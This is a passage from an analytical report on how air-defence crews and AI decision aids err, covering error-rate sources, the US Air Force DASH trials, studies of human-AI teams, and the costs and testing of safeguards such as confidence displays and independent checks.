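The analyst rarely has figures as clear as 85% and 2%. For the crew, one source of estimates is human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people make errors. The best-known handbook is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in 1983 for nuclear power plants. It has tables of error probabilities for actions such as misreading a gauge or skipping a step in a written procedure.

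Another method, J. C. Williams's Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), starts with a typical error rate for a kind of task and increases it for bad conditions. A routine, well-practised and rapid task starts at 2%. A shortage of time can multiply that by up to 11, and the analyst judges how much of the increase applies. Applying a fifth of it gives a multiplier of 3 and an error rate of 6%, while applying half gives a multiplier of 6 and a rate of 12%. Two careful analysts could therefore give the same crew error rates that differ by a factor of two.

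The methods suit slips in a procedure better than judgements about an enemy who is trying to deceive the operator. A table's error rate for misreading an altitude might be a fair guess for one step in an engagement, but the tables were drawn up for power stations, where operators don't face an enemy disguising its aircraft as airliners. The tables also give general error rates, whereas the override calculation needs separate rates for hostile and harmless tracks.

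THERP is more useful for common causes. It provides five levels of dependence between one error and the next, with a formula for each. Under high dependence, for example, an error that would otherwise have probability N has probability (1 + N) / 2 once the earlier error has happened. Applying the formulas to a crew that flags 5% of harmless tracks gives these results:

| Dependence on the aid's error | Chance that a false flag misleads the crew | False engagements if both must agree |
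|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.9 |
| Low | 10% | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 19% | 3.3 |
| High | 53% | 9.5 |
| Complete | 100% | 18 |

Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for human errors, so applying them to a person and a piece of software goes beyond their intended use. Until there are test data, however, the formulas still give the analyst a better assumption than zero dependence. The assumption that half the aid's false flags mislead the crew is close to their "high" level of dependence.

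Exercises give rates for real crews doing the real task, but they usually contain far more attacks than ordinary duty does. In an exercise where half the tracks are hostile, 98% of the tracks that the example aid flags are hostile. On duty, if 1% of tracks are hostile, only 32% of the tracks it flags are hostile. A crew that learned to trust the aid in exercises would therefore trust its flags far too much on duty, even though the aid performed equally well in both settings.

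Evidence of the aid's failures usually comes from a test on data that its developers held back from training. Those data often come from the same collection as the training data, so the test measures performance on tracks similar to those in the training data. Nagy and Miller list wrongly labelled data, unrepresentative data and a lack of rare examples among the root causes of failure. A held-back sample with the same flaws would reveal little about any of them.

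Nagy and Miller also warn against being impressed by a single accuracy figure. They think the 90% accuracy of many object recognition systems is fine for recommending shoes but not for telling a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. They then treat the remaining 10% as the likelihood that the weapon will target a church or hospital. This inference is too strong, because some of those errors would be launchers that the system failed to recognise, and the number of churches hit would also depend on how many were in view.

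An enemy can make any of these rates obsolete by changing how it attacks. The example aid's 5% miss rate comes from the attacks in the test data, which the enemy has no reason to repeat. Suppose the enemy discovers a flight profile that the aid never flags. If 11 of the 100 hostile tracks use it, the aid misses about 15 of the 100 and loses its advantage over the crew in missed engagements. If all 100 use it, the aid misses them all. Enemies also deceive people, so the same profile may defeat the crew as well.

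An aid's error rate also doesn't show that every copy of a given version makes the same mistakes. Suppose a new decoy has a 2% chance of deceiving the aid, and 20 batteries use the same version. The decoy would deceive an average of 0.4 batteries. If 20 crews without the aid each had an independent 5% chance of being deceived, the average would be one battery, so the aid looks better. But with the aid, there is a 2% chance that all 20 batteries fire at the decoy and a 98% chance that none do. With the crews, the chance that five or more fire is only about 0.3%.

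The contrast is less sharp in practice, because crews share training and doctrine, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. A force can also unintentionally end up with different versions of an aid. Nagy and Miller describe a ship that loads new training data over a poor connection, where faulty error checks could miss a corrupted file. The fault would affect only that ship, but nobody would know how its aid now behaved.

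### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) compared AI-generated and human plans on both quality and speed. The Air Force held three trials in 2025, in April, July and September, according to *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, a Turkish news report from Ekonomim. The tasks involved choosing weapons and planning operations, not deciding whether a track was hostile, so the results do not provide rates for the example above, but they do offer a real comparison that can be checked for fairness.

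After the first trial, the colonel in charge told Breaking Defense that the machines' errors were "on par with human error" after a week of coding. In the second trial, seven teams built tools to match the best available weapon to a target. Developers watched crews work without help, designed their tools, and then compared crews working with and without them. According to Henley, the tools were again as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

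A general's account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) was less favourable to the AI. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. Both accounts can be true if people made mistakes about as often as the AI did, but subtle errors are harder for a crew to catch.

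Those figures make the AI 400 times as fast per plan, but Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that machines made recommendations 16 times as fast. The two figures presumably measure different things, so neither is much use without knowing what was measured.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reviewing one tool's output as it arrived would have had about 0.6 seconds for each solution. If 70% were valid, about 1,800 would be wrong. In practice, a crew would look only at the few solutions the tool ranked highest, so the error rate among those matters far more than the overall error rate.

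In the third trial, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's. This comparison meets some of the conditions for fairness, since people and machines received the same briefing pack of about 20 pages and worked on the same problems. But Breaking Defense reports that the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The people got no such help and often forgot or misremembered the material. The organisers also deliberately put them under stress, which had no effect on the software.

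Picking the best of several tools also inflates the result. Suppose seven tools were equally good, with 85% of their plans viable, and each produced 30 plans. The highest score would average about 93% by luck alone. This effect is too small to explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the winning tool would probably score lower in a second trial.

The word "viable" is too broad for a safety analysis because it does not distinguish a plan that would miss its target from one that would hit the wrong target. The Air Force intends people to check and change the machine's plans, but the headline figures cover only unedited machine plans and human plans. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

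DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) describes a May 2026 Air Force trial called MASH, in which one tool identified and categorised objects, a second matched weapons to them, and a third generated courses of action. A captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund said the early trends on speed resembled those of previous trials, and that analysis of the data was still under way.

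Chaining tools adds a risk that testing each tool separately cannot measure. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 91% of the time. An early mistake can also be hard to spot later. If the first tool labels an airliner as a bomber, the other two may produce an excellent plan for shooting it down, and a battle manager who checks only whether the plan would work will approve it.

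The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the second trial. The laboratory has relevant expertise, but it is a partner in the programme and built the software that connects the companies' tools. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions the wing's workload analysis but gives no error rates. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the evaluators scored in the third trial, or who decided which plans were viable.

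Independent testers could answer those questions, but outsiders might not see the answers. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that in August 2026 two members of Congress asked the Defense Secretary to justify both steep cuts to the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing and his decision to classify previously unclassified weapons reports.

### Whether teams beat their better member

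Many studies outside the military have now examined whether people and AI do better together. Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from 420 papers on generative AI using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). A team at that second average would score at about the 36th percentile of its better member's results.

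The same researchers had found much the same pattern in 2024, when they analysed 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. In those experiments, the loss compared with the better member was 0.23. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, which makes the finding more convincing. The newer and larger analysis does not support the idea that teams are improving, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the earlier loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

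The average combines two opposite results. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that teams beat their better member by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People did better with the AI than without it, but they sometimes overruled it when it was right. Someone who is worse at a task than the AI may also be worse at judging when the AI has made a mistake.

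In the 1,000-track example, the aid performs better than the crew, so these findings suggest that adding the crew would produce worse results than using the aid alone. Before accepting that, the analyst should check how the experiments measured performance, because most measures of accuracy treat all errors alike. The agreement rule adds 14 missed engagements to the aid's record but removes between 9 and 17 false engagements. A force whose main priority is to avoid shooting down airliners would prefer that result, even if overall accuracy fell.

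How people and AI divide the work also seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better, relative to both people alone and the better of the two members, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. They describe this analysis as exploratory because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Dividing decisions between the crew and the aid might reduce errors in the example. Suppose 12 of the aid's 18 false flags come from 100 harmless aircraft descending towards an airfield, and the crew would wrongly flag only four of these aircraft. Ten hostile aircraft are also descending towards it, of which the aid misses one and the crew two. If the crew decides on descending aircraft and the aid on everything else, the force has six missed engagements and ten false ones. If both kinds of error count equally, the total is 16, compared with 23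 for the aid alone and at best 20 for the agreement rule. The gain depends on knowing in advance where the aid is weak, which cannot be learned from average error rates.

Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They argue that combining two judgements can be more accurate than the better one alone only if their errors are not too closely correlated and their confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. They cite Li and Steyvers, who found that a less accurate AI could be a better partner if its confidence was more informative. Guo and colleagues' simple formula for the highest tolerable correlation holds only when both parties are right about half the time, so an analyst should not apply it to a good aid and a trained crew. The theory also does not cover discussions in which people and AI arrive at a new answer.

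*Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even with examples unlike the AI's training data. The evidence is therefore weaker than one might expect for the common argument that a crew should stay involved because it can handle situations that are new to the AI.

This research doesn't settle what a trained air-defence crew would do. The 2026 analysis excluded rule-based aids, so it doesn't cover systems such as Patriot, and its results varied widely between experiments. Paid online participants gained less from AI than other participants did, which is a reason to expect trained crews to differ. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that adding a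 person always makes an aid safer, but a force still has to test its own crews.

### Whether AI must match people or exceed them

Some people argue that a force should adopt an aid once it performs as well as, or slightly better than, the crew it would assist or replace. If a force insisted on an aid that caught 99% of hostile tracks with 1% false flags, it would keep relying on a crew that makes 60 errors per 1,000 tracks when adopting the available aid would reduce that to 23. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made a similar case for self-driving cars in a 2017 RAND report. They estimated that allowing cars slightly safer than the average driver would save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Lewis (2019), in *AI Safety*, a report for the US Navy, warns against both trusting AI too much and avoiding its use, but does not set a performance standard.

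The comparison with cars is imperfect. Part of the RAND argument was that cars improve with experience on the road. An air-defence aid may go years without a real engagement, and the enemy also learns from each one.

Those who want AI to exceed human performance can point to the weaknesses in its measured error rates. The example aid's false flags could increase two and a half times, and its misses three times, before it was no better than the crew. An aid that only matched the crew in testing would have no room to get worse, and would fall below the crew as soon as the enemy did something missing from the test data.

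Comparing error rates also leaves out volume. In air defence the enemy largely determines how many tracks there are, but a force that uses AI to propose targets can choose how many to attack. If an aid lets a staff handle five times as many taskings with the same error rate, the staff will make five times as many errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra attacks achieve.

Part of this dispute is about whether to measure performance in tests or in combat. An aid's performance is likely to drop in service, so someone who wants it to match the crew in combat should want it to do considerably better than the crew in tests, by at least the size of that drop. The two sides still disagree about an aid whose average performance in combat would equal the crew's. The argument for demanding more from the aid is stronger, because one fault can affect every battery at once and make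 its worst day much worse than the crew's, even if their averages are equal.

The choice of people the aid has to match also matters. In the third DASH trial, a tool that equalled the human participants would have produced an unworkable plan about half the time. The fairest benchmark is the arrangement the force would otherwise use, with properly trained people working under normal conditions and with any older aid they already use.

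Others reject the whole comparison. The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine, however well it performs. Error rates cannot refute this argument, which applies most strongly to the veto arrangement. It also raises doubts about the consent arrangement if the operator only has time to agree.

A commander who accepts the comparison and requires an aid to be "at least as good as the crew" has not set a standard until they also say how harmful a false engagement is relative to a missed one. Suppose a different aid misses five hostile tracks and fires at 54 harmless ones, while the crew still misses 15 and fires at 45. The aid misses ten fewer hostile tracks but fires at nine more harmless ones. It is better than the crew if the two errors are equally harmful, and worse if a false engagement is twice as harmful as a missed one.

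## Choosing safeguards and testing them

Suppose a force finds that its operators approve too much bad advice from the aid, so it makes them confirm every launch twice. They will probably catch more of the aid's errors, but they will also take longer and may reject more correct advice. Before adopting a safeguard, an analyst should therefore write down which failure it is meant to reduce, which failure it could make worse, and how many seconds it adds.

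The choice of safeguard also depends on whether the crew tends to over-trust or under-trust the AI. A crew that already rejects a lot of good advice probably doesn't need another confirmation step. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who reported very high trust in an AI assistant (9 or 10) followed wrong advice most often, and those who reported trust below 5 rejected right advice most often. The correlations were strong, partly because the researchers grouped answers by trust level, which smooths out individual differences. The West Point trust scores did not predict over-reliance, perhaps because they measured attitudes to AI in general.

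### The remedies in the missile-defence study

Cruz and colleagues rely on four main remedies for the 15 failure modes in their missile scenario:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Response-time standards | Late decisions and stale advice | Over-reliance, if crews approve advice to beat the clock |
| CONOPS updates at least once a year | Rejecting good advice because a rule is old | Late decisions, if crews have not practised the new rule |
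| Refresher training every year | Over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on the content | The opposite one, if the training is one-sided |
| Letting the aid take in the operator's view | Advice that ignores what only the operator knows | Errors that the operator and the aid share |

Response-time standards include a limit on how long people can take to respond. A limit of 30 seconds would stop a crew from deliberating for 50 seconds, but the crew could meet it by approving whatever is on the display. The standard therefore also needs a measure of how often crews approve wrong advice and a safe default for when nobody answers.

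A yearly CONOPS update is too slow for a threat that changes within months. If a new enemy tactic appears at a random point in the year, the next update is six months away on average, and the staff still have to notice the tactic, write a rule and train people to use it. Monthly updates would cut the average wait to about two weeks, but crews would constantly be relearning their rules. It would be better to keep the yearly review and add a trigger for extra reviews, such as three similar cases in which the aid was right and the rule was wrong. Refresher training should likewise take place both on a regular schedule and when the aid or the threat changes.

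The fourth remedy, which the study proposes for six of the eight AI failures, can mislead a crew even when the aid calculates correctly. In the earlier example with 1,000 tracks, a track that the aid judges hostile and the crew judges harmless has about a 45% chance of being hostile. Suppose the crew enters its opinion, and the aid combines it with the radar data, arrives at 45%, and changes its recommendation to "hold fire". The recommendation now matches the crew's opinion. When the crew and the aid independently judge a track harmless, the chance that it is hostile is only 0.1%. A crew that mistakes the changed recommendation for an independent second opinion will therefore count its own opinion twice and be far too confident that the track is harmless. The display should keep the aid's original assessment visible beside the combined one.

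None of the remedies for this scenario is a test of whether crews can tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice.

### What an extra step costs

The lateness formula can put a price on any safeguard that uses up part of the time budget. With the earlier illustrative figures, the crew's median checking time is 20 seconds when it agrees with the aid and 40 seconds when it doesn't:

| Seconds the safeguard takes | Late, 50-second budget, crew agrees | Late, 50-second budget, crew disagrees | Late, 20-second budget, crew agrees |
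|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 36% | 50% |
| 2 | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| 5 | 9% | 42% | 68% |
| 10 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Adding two seconds has little effect when the time budget is 50 seconds, but it loses 7 engagements in every 100 when the budget is 20 seconds. Few experiments on safeguards report times that an analyst could use here, so the times below are estimates that a force should replace with measurements from its own exercises.

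### Showing the aid's confidence

An aid can display its estimate of the chance that each recommendation is right, which takes a second or two to read. The operator can then quickly approve recommendations rated at 99% and spend the time saved on those rated at 60%.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people worked with an AI first without extra support and then with one of several kinds of support. Those who saw the AI's confidence levels then followed it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Reliance changed little among people who received explanations or human feedback, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

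Other results are less encouraging. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, and its effect depended on the quality of the accompanying explanation. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which a confidence display helped people calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve their decisions. It also cites evidence that people can decide more accurately when an AI overstates its confidence. That is plausible if the AI is better than its users, because they follow it more often, but an air-defence crew would then also follow the aid more often when it is wrong.

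When an AI's confidence scores are inflated, the operator should require a higher score before accepting its advice. *Learning to Trust* (2026) generated confidence scores for an AI's right and wrong answers. With the standard scores, the best rule was to accept answers scored above 50%. When all the scores were shifted upwards, the best cut-off rose to 75%. Participants had a chance to find the new cut-off because they learned after every answer whether they had been right, but a crew may wait days to find out what a track was, or never find out.

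An aid's displayed confidence can be inflated unintentionally. In the earlier example, the aid's flags were right 98% of the time in an exercise but only 32% of the time on duty, where hostile tracks were much rarer. An aid that learned its confidence from the exercise would show 98% in both places. Testers should therefore use a realistic mix of tracks, group recommendations by displayed confidence, and check that about nine in ten of those marked 90% are right. If they are not, leaving the number off the display is safer.

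### Showing reasons

Explanations often make advice more persuasive without serving their purpose of helping the operator spot bad reasoning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations therefore reduced under-reliance in this experiment, but there was no evidence that they reduced over-reliance. Splitting the AI's advice by type of input made people measurably less likely to override wrong advice, so a force should not assume that separate radar and IFF assessments would make a crew more critical.

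Longer or livelier explanations can make people worse at telling when an AI is right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's prediction shown alone with predictions accompanied by several styles of AI-written explanation. People distinguished right predictions from wrong ones best when they saw the prediction alone. Those who read the most persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared.

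A more promising kind of explanation shows where and why the AI might fail. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which such explanations improved reliance. For a track that has not answered an IFF query, "No IFF reply; receiver last confirmed working three hours ago" would give the operator something to check, unlike a paragraph on why the track resembles a missile.

At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, that short warning takes two to three seconds to read and a 40-word paragraph takes ten. In a 30-second window, reading the paragraph would alone raise the share of late decisions from 50% to 88%. Full explanations belong in training and in reviews after an engagement, when people have time to read them.

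### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Asking operators for their judgement before they see the AI's advice is useful in service as well as in tests, because it records an opinion that the advice has not shaped.

The procedure is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick response to make people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on bad suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. According to the same paper, too much friction can add to people's workload, worsen their performance and reduce their trust.

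Operators who first commit to their own answer may also become harder to correct. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covered 206 cases in which 27 participants had first given a different answer from the AI. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. Someone with an even chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people were probably keeping some wrong answers too.

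*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, summarises studies in which people relied more on an AI when they had little time to look at a case before seeing its suggestion. People who had enough time after seeing the suggestion accepted fewer suggestions blindly. A procedure that has operators form their own judgement first could therefore lose much of its benefit if it leaves them too little time to consider the AI's recommendation.

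The following example, with invented figures, puts a price on this. Of 1,000 tracks, 100 are hostile. The aid recommends firing at 95 of the hostile tracks and 18 harmless ones. With no safeguard, the crew approves 90 of the right recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones. When operators must give their own judgement first, they approve 88 right recommendations and only 6 wrong ones. If the aid's advice is ready but stays hidden until they answer, the step takes 10 seconds. If they answer while the aid is still working, it takes none of their time budget. An approval that comes after the deadline launches nothing, and the share of late approvals comes from the table above, using the figures for crews that agree with the aid:

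| Procedure | Missed, 60-second window | False, 60-second window | Missed, 30-second window | False, 30-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first judgement | 16 | 11 | 55 | 6 |
| First judgement delays the advice by 10 seconds | 23 | 5 | 89 | 1 |
| First judgement while the aid is working | 18 | 6 | 56 | 3 |

In the 60-second window, the 10-second version prevents six false engagements and adds seven missed ones. Only about two of the seven come from crews rejecting good advice, and the other five come from lateness. The safeguard is worth having if a false engagement is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a missed one. In the 30-second window, it prevents five false engagements but adds 34 missed ones, so a false engagement would have to be more than about 6.5 times as harmful as a missed one to justify it.

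Asking the question earlier keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the drawbacks, provided that operators judge as well in the first ten seconds as they would later, when the radar has collected more data. If they don't, a judgement recorded that early may be little better than a guess.

### Warning that a track is unfamiliar

An aid can compare each track with those in its test data and warn the operator when it finds no similar track. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, describes such checks as part of "metacognition", in which an AI system monitors its own uncertainty and likely failures. When the system detects a problem, it alerts the operator and reverts to manual operation. Johnson, an engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, also advised the study by Cruz and colleagues.

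The closest experimental evidence comes from West Point, where cadets switched answers more often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as well tested. But the researchers chose the description at random, so it did not indicate which aircraft the adviser was likely to get wrong. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a warning would reduce errors.

The detector can give more false alarms than justified warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tracks are truly unfamiliar, and the detector warns about 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It gives 16 justified warnings and 49 needless ones. Crews may learn to ignore the warnings because about three-quarters are needless, and they may also start rejecting good advice on familiar tracks. An enemy could fly strangely on purpose so that the aid keeps handing tracks back to an overloaded crew. A decoy that closely imitates an ordinary aircraft might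 trigger no warning.

Reading the warning takes a second, but responding to it can take much longer. If the aid withdraws its recommendation with 15 seconds left, and a crew takes a median of 40 seconds to check a track without it, about 95% of the decisions will be late. The aid should therefore run the comparison as soon as it has a track and repeat it as data arrive. It should also keep showing the sensor data and the track's history after it withdraws its recommendation, because the crew will need both.

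### A second independent check

A second check could come from another person, another sensor or another AI model. Its value depends on whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that produced the recommendation. A second copy of that model would repeat its mistake and make it look better supported.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers on 348 people recruited online. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an answer, saw advice and explanations from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

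The results for panels of three show the trade-off between the two kinds of error. In this table, over-reliance means giving up a right answer when the majority of the panel was wrong, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the majority was right:

| Task | Over-reliance, panel unanimous | Over-reliance, one AI dissents | Under-reliance, panel unanimous | Under-reliance, one AI dissents |
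|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 46% | 69% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 41% | 63% |

When one adviser dissented, over-reliance fell by roughly half, but people also ignored far more good advice. The researchers did not assign the dissents at random, and advisers may have disagreed more often on hard cases, so case difficulty may explain part of the difference. Three advisers gave better results than one on two of the three tasks. Five advisers gave no further improvement, and when they split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

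The three advisers were also less independent than they might seem, because Tsuchiya and Baba drew them from one family of models trained on the same 500 cases. For an air-defence aid, a better second check would use different evidence, such as a call to the unit that controls friendly flights. During the Tornado engagement, such outside information might have helped much more than another look at the same radar data.

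People may also relax when they know that somebody else is checking. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) gives the example of drivers who drove faster and closer to other cars when they had anti-lock brakes, but adds that the link between safety measures and risk-taking is less simple than early research suggested. If one careful checker catches 80% of errors, two who work independently catch 96%. If each relaxes and catches only half, together they catch 75%, fewer than one careful checker would catch alone.

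The time that checks add depends on whether they run in parallel. If two people must both approve and each needs a median of 20 seconds, at least one will be late in about 12% of engagements with a 50-second limit and 75% of those with a 20-second limit. A second machine might add only the two or three seconds it takes to compare its answer, unless the answers differ.

### Checking for gaps with Johnson's four kinds

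All five of these safeguards act after the aid has formed a judgement. They can help the crew catch an error, but they don't make the aid wrong less often. Johnson's four kinds of safeguard are a useful check on this sort of imbalance:

| Kind | What it means for an aid | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | The model is less likely to learn the wrong thing | A model its designers can interpret; removing variables that do not cause the outcome |
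| Safety reserves | The developers allow a margin for what they do not know | Validating the training data; more time and resources for training and validation |
| Safe failure | The system stays safe when it goes wrong | Manual override; alerts when the aid is uncertain; explanations |
| Procedures | People take precautions during operations | Audits, training, posted warnings and continuing evaluation |

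Most of the remedies in the missile scenario are procedures or vague calls for better "programming", and none validates the training data. Sorting them into this table would leave the row for safety reserves almost empty and put only one clear entry under safe failure, which is to keep error detection switched on.

An example in Johnson's talk shows why that empty row matters. A 2021 thesis by Daniel Edwards trained models to predict whether a ship with a laser weapon would defeat a drone swarm. For ships that fired at the armed drone first, the best model was right in 33 of 34 simulations, or 97%. But ships using that tactic won 89% of the time, so a model that always predicted victory would have been right about 30 times in 34. A reserve would mean testing the model on many more losing engagements before anyone relied on the 97%.

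The four kinds classify safeguards by how they work, not by which human error they prevent. A force could have safeguards of all four kinds and still have none that reduces under-reliance. Johnson and colleagues' list of failure modes includes operators who trust the system too little, trust it too much, ignore it or misunderstand its recommendations, so the analyst should also check the safeguards against those four problems.

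### An acceptance test

Before a force puts an aid into service, it should test the aid, the crew and the safeguards together. The test should have separate limits for over-reliance and under-reliance, based on the harm the commander is prepared to accept.

Suppose the commander will accept at most two false engagements and ten missed ones per 1,000 tracks, and the aid performs as in the earlier example. It recommends firing at 18 harmless tracks, so the crew may approve no more than two of those, or about 11%. The aid already misses 5 of the 100 hostile tracks, so the crew may miss only five of the 95 it flags, or about 5%, whether by rejecting the recommendation or approving it too late. But with a 60-second window, late approvals alone account for 6%. The force can therefore predict before any simulator trial that this aid would probably fail, and that training crews to trust it more would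 not be enough. It would need faster advice, a longer detection range or a different engagement mode.

The test itself could run as follows:

1. Fix the limits, the scoring rules and the number of trials in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.
2. Plant wrong advice among mostly right advice. Include false identities, out-of-date recommendations and missing alerts. In most cases the sensor data should contain enough evidence to expose the mistake. Cases in which a sensor fault misleads everybody need a separate score, because they test the system's independence and not the crew's attention.
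3. Use crews like those who will do the job, with the normal display, workload, rules of engagement and deadlines. Rosbach and colleagues found that a countdown increased the weight experts gave to an AI's advice, so a test without one could make the crew look more sceptical than it will be on duty.
4. Run matched trials with and without each optional safeguard, and record both kinds of error and the time taken.
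5. Pass the system only if it meets every limit. A very low over-reliance rate should not compensate for an under-reliance rate that is too high.

Exercises can reproduce deadlines more easily than real consequences. In *Raising the Stakes*, people tended to defer to wrong advice more often when the stakes were higher, though the result was not firm. A low-stakes exercise might therefore understate over-reliance.

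A measured rate just under the limit is not enough, for the sample-size reasons given earlier. To show with 95% confidence that over-reliance is below 10%, the force could run 61 independent trials with wrong advice and allow no more than two failures. Crews whose true rate is 2% would pass about 88% of the time, but crews whose true rate is 5% would pass only about 41% of the time, even though they are also within the limit. A larger test would fail fewer crews that meet the limit.

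The force should repeat the test after each change to the model, the display or the doctrine. A new model can be more accurate on average but more dangerous with a particular crew. Suppose the old version made ten errors in 100 tracks, all on low-flying aircraft, and the crew learned to check those. The new version makes five errors, all on high-flying aircraft, which the crew has learned to accept with little checking. If the crew caught eight of the old errors but catches only one of the new ones, missed errors rise from two to four.

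A full crew test after every monthly data update would be expensive. A reasonable compromise is to replay a fixed set of tracks through each new version automatically, along with some fresh ones so that developers cannot tune the aid to the set. If errors appear in new places, or the aid's advice changes on an important class of track, the crews take the full test again. The developers should not decide alone that an update is too small to count. Christianson and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software made a changed aircraft handle like an older model. This let Boeing present it as an update and avoid much of the pilot training that a new aircraft would have required. Faulty sensor data later led the software to force two aircraft into repeated dives, and everyone on board died. The software was not AI, but AI developers face the same temptation to call a change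 minor. Christianson and colleagues recommend introducing AI gradually in training and other events before fully certifying it.

### Monitoring advice and overrides in service

An acceptance test assesses the aid and its crews at a single point in time, so the force has to keep measuring both afterwards. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, which Mezzacappa and colleagues cite, calls for real-time monitoring, confidence metrics and user feedback. Christianson and colleagues argue that militaries should monitor operators as well as the AI, much as air forces continually evaluate both aircraft and aircrew.

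For each recommendation, the log should contain:

- the advice, the displayed confidence, the time, and the versions of the model and doctrine in use
- the operator's own judgement, if the procedure asks for one before the advice appears
- whether the operator accepted, changed or rejected the advice, or did not answer
- the decision time and the time that was available
- what the track turned out to be, how anyone found out, and how certain they are.

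Analysts cannot separate reliance from simple agreement without the operator's own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also makes this point. Asking for a judgement on every track would burden operators, so a force could ask for one on a random sample of routine tracks.

The override rate, which is the share of recommendations that operators reject, is the simplest figure to take from the log and the easiest to misread. Suppose it falls from 12.5% to 5% over a year. These invented figures show two ways in which that could happen:

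| Per 1,000 recommendations | At the start | A year later, if the aid has improved | A year later, if the crew checks less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 24 | 32 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 45 | 26 | 18 |
| Override rate | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 20 | 6 | 68 |

If the aid has improved, the crew still catches 80% of its errors, and fewer get through than at the start. If the crew is checking less, it catches only 32%, and more than three times as many get through as at the start. A commander who sees only the override rate can't tell which has happened.

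The best way to tell the two apart is to calculate the share of wrong advice that operators reject, which requires knowing what each track actually was. Flight plans and later radio contact identify most aircraft in routine traffic, but it is harder to identify an object that left after the crew held fire. Analysts should therefore investigate a random sample of tracks, including those on which the crew and the aid agreed, and not only the ones that caused trouble. They also need enough cases of wrong advice to compare. If operators rejected eight of ten wrong recommendations in one quarter and six of ten in the next, the difference could easily be chance.

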